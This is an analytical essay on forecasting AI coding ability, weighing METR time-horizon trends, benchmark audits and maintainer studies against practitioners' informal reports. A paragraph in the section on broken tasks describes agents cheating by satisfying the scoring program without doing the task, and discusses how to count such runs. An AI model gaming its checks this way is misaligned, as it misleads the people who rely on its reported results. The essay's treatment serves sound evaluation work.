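# Weighing practitioner reports against benchmark trends when forecasting AI coding ability

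## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasts of AI coding ability estimate when AI systems will write and debug software as well as a specified group of human programmers. Forecasters rely mainly on scores from standard test sets, which they can plot over time, and on programmers' informal accounts of what worked and what failed. In 2025, two studies by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, showed how far test scores and performance in ordinary work can diverge. One found that the length of software task the best language models could complete was doubling about every seven months, according to emptysqua.re's review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The other was an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*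 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that access to AI tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had sped them up.

Both findings can be correct. The seven-month doubling describes models working alone on self-contained tasks, while the experiment compared people with and without AI help on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Neither measured whether an AI system codes as well as an average programmer. To use either result, a forecaster has to decide what "as well as an average programmer" means, which most public forecasting questions on the subject leave at least partly open.

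### Benchmarks and practitioner reports

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can compare scores across models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses an early, simple one to test Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on code. Each task briefly describes one Python function. The model writes the function, and a program runs it against unit tests, which check that particular inputs produce the right outputs. An ordinary language model solved none of the problems. With one attempt at each, Codex solved 28.8%, and a version trained further on similar functions solved 37.7%.

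The success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. When the researchers drew 100 attempts per problem and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability, the rate rose from 37.7% to 44.5%. When they kept whichever attempt passed the unit tests, it rose to 77.5%, but most users don't already have a complete set of tests for the code they want. If every problem had the same 37.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − (1 − 0.377)^100, which is practically 1. In fact, all 100 attempts failed on 22.5% of the problems, so failures cluster in particular problems and repetition does little for the hardest of them.

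Newer benchmarks mostly test coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running tests. The software that supplies the tools, a memory and instructions is called the harness, or scaffold. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a better harness can raise the score with no change in the model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs one such benchmark, MirrorCode. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without access to the internet or the original code, and hidden tests check whether the copy behaves like the original. Epoch AI believes the most complex of these tasks would take a human engineer months without AI. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 Anthropic model, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines.

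A practitioner report is an informal account by someone who used an AI system for real programming work, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. These reports appear on blogs, on forums and in the comments under prediction markets, including those on Manifold, a site where users bet, mostly with play money, on questions that other users write and usually resolve. One commenter on Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able...* (2024), a question about programs of 2,000 lines, thought that models could probably do it already, with really good documentation and many attempts. Another replied that they coded with language models every day and that none came close. The second commenter added that "many attempts" would almost certainly break the rule against human intervention, so the two differed partly over what counted as success and may not have disagreed about any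 fact.

A benchmark counts both failures and successes on the same tasks for one model after another, which gives forecasters a trend to extrapolate. But a machine usually has to grade the work, so someone must define a correct answer in advance. In ordinary programming, a good part of the job is finding out what a colleague wanted, fitting the change into old code, and maintaining it afterwards. Practitioner reports do cover this part. For example, a programmer might report throwing away an agent's work because checking it would have taken longer than redoing it, which a unit test can't show. But readers rarely learn how many attempts such a report represents, how hard the task was, or how skilled the writer was at instructing the model, so even a hundred reports spread over three years don't establish a trend.

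### What "an average programmer's level" could mean

A forecast about the "average" programmer needs to specify a population, because first-year students, people who write occasional scripts and full-time professionals have very different medians. Even wording that looks specific can leave the standard unclear. The standard in Manifold's question *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* was a programmer "just out of undergrad" who takes written task descriptions, edits the code, writes tests, submits changes for review and goes back and forth with managers. In April 2025 traders gave it a 60% chance. The question's creator resolved it NO on 6 January 2026, explaining that they did not find it useful to give Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a junior developer's amount of work and then just review the result.

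A user called AdamK objected that the median new graduate is not very good, and that it made no sense to call the best AI set-ups worse. Another user, Isaac King, had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project that King thought anyone worth hiring could do easily. AdamK asked in return what share of American computer science graduates of 2019 who found full-time programming jobs could have met King's specification in under 80 hours, and offered 80% as a very generous upper bound. King was comparing Claude with people King would hire, while AdamK was using the broader group of graduates whom any employer had hired.

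Even with the population settled, "average" could be a mean or a median. Suppose five programmers close 2, 3, 4, 6 and 35 issues in a month. The median is 4 and the mean is 10, which only one of the five reaches. The median is the better reading, since one exceptional person can't move it much.

The choice of task probably matters more than the choice of people. At the easy end is an item in the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who questioned 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023: concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. The same survey has a much larger item, a website built from scratch that handles payments securely, from a set of specifications and with no further human input. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level...* (2021) concerns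 contest puzzles, which are hard but short and come with an exact statement of what counts as correct. (Metaculus is a forecasting site that combines its users' probabilities; in March 2025 their median answer was 2027.)

Other questions measure difficulty by the length of the code. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or through conversation with a non-expert. LordNPython (2023), in *When will a free and public AI be able to write working...*, set the threshold at 50,000 lines, and Metaculus annulled the question a year later. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty. The toolkit in Epoch AI's benchmark is well over 10,000 lines, but the agent that rebuilt it had a finished program's behaviour to match,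 which is a far more exact target than a non-expert's description. Metaculus forecasters gave a version of Marcus's feat a 90% chance before 2030, but gave only 63% to what sounds like a smaller job in Anthony's *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*. Forecasting on Anthony's question had already closed, which may account for some of the difference.

The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is at the far end of the range. It is a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The full definition requires that the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The definition covers the coding part of AI research but not the choice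 of what to research. A forecast for the superhuman coder is a poor substitute for a forecast about average programmers, because it sets a much higher bar for skill and speed in a narrower line of work.

Forecasting questions also differ in the success rate they require. The contest question requires 80% on the first try, and Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase before 2026?* requires about 95% across common programming languages. (To refactor code is to reorganise it without changing what it does.) A figure like 95% means little without the unit of work. An agent that handles each issue correctly 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through a month of 20 issues without an error, if its errors are independent and nobody catches them. Marcus's "bug-free" is stricter than the standard people apply to each other, since working professionals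 regularly ship bugs. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code...*, a Manifold market based on Marcus's prediction, calls the term silly and untestable and loosens it. A fairer standard is the success rate that the comparison group achieves on the same work.

Cost and access to the system tend to get less attention. Manifold's question about 2,000-line programs counts only models that the question's creator can use through a free trial or for less than about $50. At the end of 2024, that excluded OpenAI's o1-pro and o3, which were among the strongest systems. AI 2027 counts a system inside the leading company even if nobody outside can use it. Grace and colleagues ask when a task becomes "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". The same ability could therefore have three different arrival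 dates, which could easily be a year or two apart.

The remaining choice is what feedback to allow. Human programmers run their code, read the errors and try again, so a rule that forbids an AI system from doing the same tests something people never have to do. Manifold's refactoring question sensibly allows one final submission, with as many internal rounds of testing as necessary beforehand. But if a user reads each failed attempt and explains what went wrong, the user has done some of the debugging. Banning all human comments would still be too strict, because junior programmers get code review without being considered less capable.

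### Who decides that it has happened

Some forecasting questions are easy to resolve. Anyone can resolve Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?* (2025) by looking up the top score on a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The drawback, according to Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, is that people replace the question they care about with a proxy that is easier to evaluate, and the proxy then turns out to be easier for AI than the original, as happened when people took chess for a test of reasoning.

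Questions that stay close to real work have the opposite problem. One person's practitioner report decided the entry-level coder question, and the creator's stated reason did not involve a benchmark. The creator argued that further discussion was unnecessary because the market already agreed. But traders who expect the creator to judge by personal experience will bet on that experience, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the AI. The refactoring question falls between the two. Its creator hoped to use public benchmarks, which did not yet exist, and otherwise planned to go by the consensus on online forums.

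Even careful wording can leave it unclear whether a milestone has been met. The survey item on Python code describes a system "given only" a specification of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an analysis of an earlier round of the survey, counted the item as achieved by Codex. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, disagreed because Codex had learned from open-source code that contains quicksort many times over, and so had much more to work from than the item permits. The author replied that "given" refers to what the system receives at the moment of the task, and that the item would otherwise have said "trained only on". Both readings are reasonable, but the milestone was met in 2021 under the author's reading, while under Stein-Perlman's no large language model trained on public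 code can ever meet it.

Participants had a similar argument on Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans...*, a market on coding ability at the start of 2027. One held that "coding ability" must cover all of a software engineer's technical work, including system design, monitoring and repairs to live services, because AI 2027 compares its agents with professional developers rather than contest entrants. Another agreed with this definition but thought the stated criteria had implied a different one.

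### Three versions of the question

The remedy is to settle every choice in advance and forecast more than one version. The three versions below run from loose to strict. Their exact thresholds are conventions that a forecaster with a different purpose could change.

1. The short-task version (loose). The tasks are self-contained: a written description of one function or short script that would take a working programmer less than an hour. An AI system on public sale solves at least as large a share of a fixed set as the median person who writes code at least once a month, students and hobbyists included. Hidden tests decide. The system may run its own code before it submits, but it submits once, gets no human help and costs no more per task than an hour of a programmer's pay.

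2. The issue version (middle). The tasks are real bug reports and feature requests, newer than the system's training data, in repositories of at least 10,000 lines. Each would take a professional between an hour and a working day. Maintainers who do not know whether a person or a machine wrote a change accept the system's changes at least as often as those of the median full-time professional who is new to the repository. Each side gets one round of written comments. The cost per accepted change, reviewers' time included, is no higher than the human's.

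3. The job version (strict). For six months an AI system does all the technical work of the median full-time professional on an existing product: features, debugging, failures in the live service, and written discussion with managers and colleagues. It gets the supervision that a person in the post would get and costs no more than that person's total pay. The organisers list at least 30 such placements in advance, and in at least half of them the employer judges the work as good as a human's or better.

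A benchmark can settle the short-task version almost on its own, provided that a proper sample of human coders also attempts the problems. For the issue version, a benchmark can rule out a system that fails hidden tests on most issues, but passing them isn't enough to meet the standard, because maintainers may still refuse the changes. Blind review would settle whether a system meets it. Without that, forecasters have to rely on large numbers of practitioner reports and on records of which changes projects accepted.

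No current benchmark comes close to six months of employment, so evidence for the job version has to come from workplaces. A single striking report can't show whether the standard has been met, because the standard concerns a median. Even 30 placements leave a standard error of about nine percentage points when the true share is one half. Benchmarks can still provide evidence against success, since a system that can't yet handle separate issues is unlikely to hold down a job made up largely of them. For the same reason, a forecaster's probabilities for any given date should normally fall from the short-task version to the issue version and again to the job version. If they rise instead, the forecaster has probably changed the meaning of "average" between versions.

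The short-task version has very likely come true already. Agents can rebuild a 16,000-line program, so it would be odd if they still lagged behind occasional coders on single functions. The forecaster must then estimate when it came true, giving a probability distribution over past years. Mid-2021 is a plausible early limit because Codex scored 28.8% on first attempts, and an occasional coder with an hour for each function would probably do better. The late limit is the date of the first public system whose score clearly beats that of a measured human sample. If nobody measured the humans at the time, the range stays wide.

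Forecasters can easily miss that an event has already happened. Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) resolved as of 7 July 2021, although the displayed median forecast was 16 November 2026 and even the lower quartile was in March 2023. OpenAI's Codex paper also came out in July 2021, so Codex probably triggered the resolution, though the matching date is only circumstantial evidence. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the survey's quicksort item to 2021 as well, yet the AI researchers who answered that item in 2022 forecast it for 2025.

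## Draw a baseline from benchmark trends

Once the question is fixed, a forecaster can work out a date from benchmark trends alone, before reading any practitioner reports. Percentage scores are awkward for this because they stop at 100%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from feature changes in real repositories, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Another eight months at that pace would take it to 137%. METR's time horizon has no ceiling, because tasks can always be longer, and it has become the usual starting point for forecasts of coding ability.

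### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers first timed people with relevant expertise on each task. They then estimated how a model's chance of success depends on the human time, and found the task length at which that chance falls to 50% (Fox, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*).

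The second step uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of b.

Two published points are enough to recover a model's curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.5. On that curve, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of tasks that take a month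 of working time. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a five-hour horizon will fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones.

Task length is a useful scale because it predicts success well. In its 2025 post "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", METR suggested that this is because agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than supplying the skill or knowledge that any single step needs. A ten-hour task has more steps that can go wrong than a ten-minute one, even if no step is harder.

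A 12-hour horizon doesn't show what share of programmers would have finished the same 12-hour tasks, or how many of them the model would beat. METR takes the human time for a task from the people who succeeded at it, so the measure leaves out how often people fail. The people it timed also weren't a sample of the profession. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. To turn a horizon into a claim about the median programmer, a forecaster needs the success rate of median programmers on the same tasks with the same time limit, which METR's chart doesn't include.

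### From a trend to a date

On a chart with release dates along the bottom and the logarithm of the horizon up the side, steady exponential growth is a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time, and the time left until a target is

days to target = doubling time × log2(target / present)

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in April 2026 METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that February, was 12 hours. To reach a target of 160 hours, roughly a working month, the horizon has to double log2(160/12) = 3.74 times.

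How long that takes depends on which past period the forecaster extrapolates from. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of its task suite in January, the doubling time was 88.6 days for models released since 2024, 130.8 days for those released since 2023, and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. At those rates, models would reach the target 331, 489 or 734 days after mid-February 2026, which is January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028.

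The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The choice of success rate matters about as much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from early 2026. Witkin, though a critic of the chart, notes that 80% horizons have improved at a similar rate to 50% horizons, so a forecaster can use the same doubling times for both.

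| Starting point | Doublings to 160 hours | Days at 88.6 | Days at 130.8 | Days at 196.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 12 hours (50% success) | 3.74 | 331 | 489 | 734 |
| Opus 4.6, low end, 5 hours | 5.00 | 443 | 654 | 983 |
| Opus 4.6, high end, 66 hours | 1.28 | 113 | 167 | 251 |
| Mythos Preview, 4 hours (80% success) | 5.32 | 472 | 696 | 1,046 |

The 50% rows alone range from under four months to more than two and a half years, so a forecaster who quotes only the 331-day figure leaves out most of that range.

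All three doubling times predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. (Alexander Barry's METR *Note* on how modelling choices affect the estimates dates from the same month.) The effect on the trend is probably small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the line since 2024 covers roughly eight doublings, so applying the full cut to the recent end of the line would lengthen the 88.6-day doubling time by about 4%. The 12-hour figure shouldn't need the same adjustment, because Lee reported it after the correction.

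Choosing between the doubling times is harder. One argument for the fastest is that it describes the models now on sale, whereas a long average can hide a real change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, put recent growth at about ten times a year (a doubling every 110 days), up from about three times a year before 2024. But it also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that pass some check, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. On that view, laboratories got a burst of progress by rapidly expanding a form of training that had been cheap, and they can't expand it at that rate for long.

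More recent evidence suggests that at least one company has sped up again. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If time horizons followed that index, which is far from certain, a doubling time of 131 days would become 69. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most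 informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

The 131-day figure seems a reasonable central estimate, with the other two as a fast and a slow case. A rough check using Lee's list supports it. GPT-4 could complete 4-minute tasks in March 2023, and 35 months later Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings of about 142 days each.

### METR's update of November 2026

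By the spring of 2026, the best models were nearing the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its horizon. This is why the top of its interval was 66 hours. Near the top of the scale, a better model gets a longer horizon mainly because it did well on a handful of tasks.

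On 20 November, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research and development. As before, models attempted a large suite of tasks that humans had also completed, and the researchers measured difficulty by how long the humans took. They also added much longer tasks, whose human times they estimated, and tasks where a good answer is less clearly defined, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review.

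Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the new tasks show why. Timing a person on a task of several weeks is expensive, and few people will do it for a benchmark, so researchers increasingly have to estimate human times. Any error in those estimates causes an error in the horizon. For the judgement tasks, no program can check whether an evaluation is useful, so the score depends on the opinions of a few experts at one organisation, who may have particular tastes.

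Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The way models are trained is a likely reason for the shortfall. Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Epoch AI gave a similar caution about its own evidence that AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

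The update therefore helps most with the short-task version of the question, and probably with the issue version. The job version includes deciding what to build and talking to people who disagree about it, and forecasters have much less data to extrapolate from for those skills. If every model's designs so far are useless, there is no trend to extrapolate, and the first useful design might come with the next release or in several years.

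### What maintainers make of code that passes

Even within coding, a program's verdict can differ from a person's. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most widely quoted coding benchmark, draws its 500 issues from 12 projects. A model edits the code, and unit tests decide whether the patch (the set of changes) is right. In March 2026 METR published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a study of whether the people who run such projects would accept patches that pass. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review, and to merge it is to accept it into the project.)

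METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a machine. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons.

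Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%, meaning that maintainers accepted its patches half as often as human patches already known to be good enough.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches merely ignored the project's style or were needlessly long. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the original problem, despite passing the tests.

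The finding on the rate of improvement is much weaker. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, this just misses the usual threshold for significance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to be evidence of a difference. The results also varied by project, with the gap widening over time at Sphinx and, if anything, narrowing at scikit-learn.

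METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their projects' usual automated checks, and might have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers part of one benchmark with one harness. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the result may not carry over to larger pieces of work.

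A forecaster could apply the correction by subtracting 24 points or by halving the score. For a model that scores 80% on the tests, subtracting gives 56% and halving gives 40%. The study doesn't show which rule is better, because its models covered a limited range of scores, and the gap between the two results widens as scores rise. Both figures are probably too low for the issue version of the question, which allows one round of written comments, because complaints about style are the sort of problem a model can fix once someone points them out.

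### Broken tasks and leaked answers

The tests can also be wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI audited two of the main benchmarks for flawed tests. The first was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI said in February had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

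OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its issues and the human fixes are public, and laboratories train their models on public code. A contaminated model can pass by reproducing a fix it memorized, even if it couldn't have worked it out. It may also pass a flawed test that rejects correct solutions, because it has memorized the function name or output that the test requires. Contamination and flawed tests can therefore hide each other. A very high score on a benchmark with many unfair tests should make a forecaster more suspicious of contamination.

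Contamination can distort a trend as well as raise a score. Suppose true ability rises from 40% to 60% between two models. The first model's training data contained none of the answers, but the second model can reproduce fixes from its training data for a quarter of the problems it would otherwise fail. The second model scores 70%, so the apparent gain is 30 points instead of 20. Newer models tend to be trained on newer data, collected after people have had more time to copy and discuss old benchmark problems, so contamination would usually make progress look faster than it is.

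The obvious defence is to use tasks newer than the training data, as the issue version of the question requires. Epoch AI takes two precautions to keep the agent from looking up the answer during the test, but neither removes what a model learned in training. It allows no network access, and it deletes the part of each project's history after the issue, where the human fix would be.

OpenAI had advised people to move to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It then audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

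Some faults lower the score and others raise it. Good solutions fail when tests require details missing from the instructions, or when the instructions are incomplete or misleading. Incomplete solutions pass when tests check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. If it passed all the broken tasks, it solved 72% of the sound ones. Its real score is therefore between 72% and 100%, which is too wide a range to extrapolate from.

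Agents that cheat during the test raise a similar problem for time horizons. An agent might find the scoring program and write code that satisfies it without doing the task. Researchers can count such a run as a success, count it as a failure, or leave it out. If a model passes 6 of 10 tasks of a certain length, 2 of them by cheating, its success rate is 60% with the cheated runs counted as successes, 40% with them counted as failures, and 50% (4 of 8) with them left out. On a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, a similar shift at every length would make the longest of the three horizon estimates four times the shortest. For a forecast about useful work, counting the cheated runs as failures is usually right, because an employer wouldn't accept them. But the model might do some of those tasks honestly if it were strictly told not to cheat, so the lower figure can understate its ability.

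### The transfer gap

The maintainer study measured one difference between a benchmark and ordinary work. The transfer gap is the combined effect of all such differences, expressed as a factor. If a model has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks but a 3-hour horizon in a company's repositories, the gap is 4.

There are good reasons to expect a gap. METR's paper lists several ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones, and Witkin quotes them at length. A program can score every task, which tends to rule out those that need sensible value judgements. None involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require economy with a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. An engineer who repairs a live payment system has to cope with all of these. (Horizons also vary a good deal by type of task, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has tried to quantify.)

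Naam's estimate of the gap is the largest in recent writing. He compared horizons predicted from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google released about agents in their own research. At 80% success he puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based predictions are 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap comes from how people count the hours. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task, and a specialist who knows the code could finish much sooner. Naam reports estimates that this familiarity alone could account for a factor of up to ten. If the full ten applies, only a factor of three or four is left for everything that makes real work messier. Which gap to use depends on the question. The issue version compares the AI with a professional who is new to the repository, so the familiarity factor should mostly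 be excluded. It should be included in the job version, which compares the AI with someone who has been in the post for months.

The trend here also depends on the success rate used to define the time horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough logistic fit through those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled roughly every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% horizon from the same fit barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam concludes from the 80% horizon that real-world progress is far slower than the forecasts, but the 50% horizon in the same data gives his argument much less support.

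Two bands are thin evidence for either conclusion, and the 80% figures are weaker because they lie well outside the range the bands cover. The mix of work may also have changed, because researchers tend to give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A single transfer gap for "real work" is therefore a simplification, and a forecaster interested in a particular kind of programming would do better with a figure from similar work.

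For general software work, a gap of about 3 with a range from 1 to 10 seems defensible as a starting value, which practitioner reports can later move. The formula for the date takes it in easily:

days to target = doubling time × log2(gap × target / present)

A gap of 3 adds 1.58 doublings. At 131 days each, the working month moves from 489 days away to 696.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

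The problems above cause two kinds of error. An error in level multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. This moves the whole trend line up or down and shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of days, however distant the target is. An error in slope changes the doubling time, so its effect on the forecast date grows with the number of doublings left to reach the target.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in METR's human task times affects its results. METR treats these times as exactly known, but some are averages of very few successful attempts, and others are METR's own estimates because no human succeeded. Accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people shifted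 them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 157 days at the middle rate.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Recent models, whose horizons depend on the hard tasks, would then look less advanced than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

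A change of tasks can also alter the slope without any change in the models. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its suite, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. These revisions steepened the trend, shortening the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The switch makes the projected date for tasks that take a working month about 76 days earlier.

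Harness upgrades are easy to misread in the same way. Epoch AI overhauled its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. If every model is run on the new harness, the upgrade causes at most an error in the overall level of the scores. But if older models keep their old scores, the jump looks like progress by the newer models in the trend. Epoch AI avoids this by showing only results from the new version in its default chart.

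A constant transfer gap delays the date by a fixed amount. If the gap is widening, as Naam believes, ordinary work improves more slowly than the benchmark. For example, if the benchmark horizon doubles every 131 days and the gap doubles every year, the horizon in ordinary work doubles every 204 days (1/131 − 1/365 = 1/204). The maintainer study is the most direct test of whether the gap widens, but its result on that point was too weak to rely on. Until better evidence appears, a constant gap is the simpler assumption, and a widening gap can serve as the slow case.

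For a target as close as one working month, errors in the level and in the doubling time are of similar size. The factor of 2.3 in the level moves the date by 157 days in either direction, and the fastest and slowest of METR's doubling times give dates 403 days apart. For a target of 1,000 hours, about six months of work, the error in the level still moves the date by 157 days in either direction, but the fastest and slowest dates are 689 days apart.

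## Judge a single report of success or failure

After setting a baseline from benchmarks, a forecaster can assess practitioner reports one at a time. Demonstrations are the most useful because others can inspect the product and test the claims made about it. Whether a report describes a success or a failure, how the result came about matters more than the headline, and eight questions cover most of what a reader needs to know.

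1. Which model and harness did the author use, and when? A failure in a free chat window in 2024 is hardly evidence about a coding agent in 2026.
2. Who wrote the specification? An exact one removes much of the difficulty.
3. How many attempts did it take? An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts, and the author may publish only that one.
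4. How much did a person intervene? Designing tests, restarting stuck agents and dividing up the work all count, even if the person typed no code.
5. Who checked the result, and how? Hidden tests are better evidence than tests the agent could see, and months of use by strangers are better than either.
6. Was similar code already public? If so, contamination is possible, just as it is with benchmarks.
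7. Can others inspect the product? With a repository and build instructions, a sceptic can often find out in an afternoon what the author left out.
8. What does the author gain? Nearly everyone has some interest, so the most credible statements are the ones that go against it.

Where a report leaves a question open, it is safer to assume the less impressive answer.

### The C compiler

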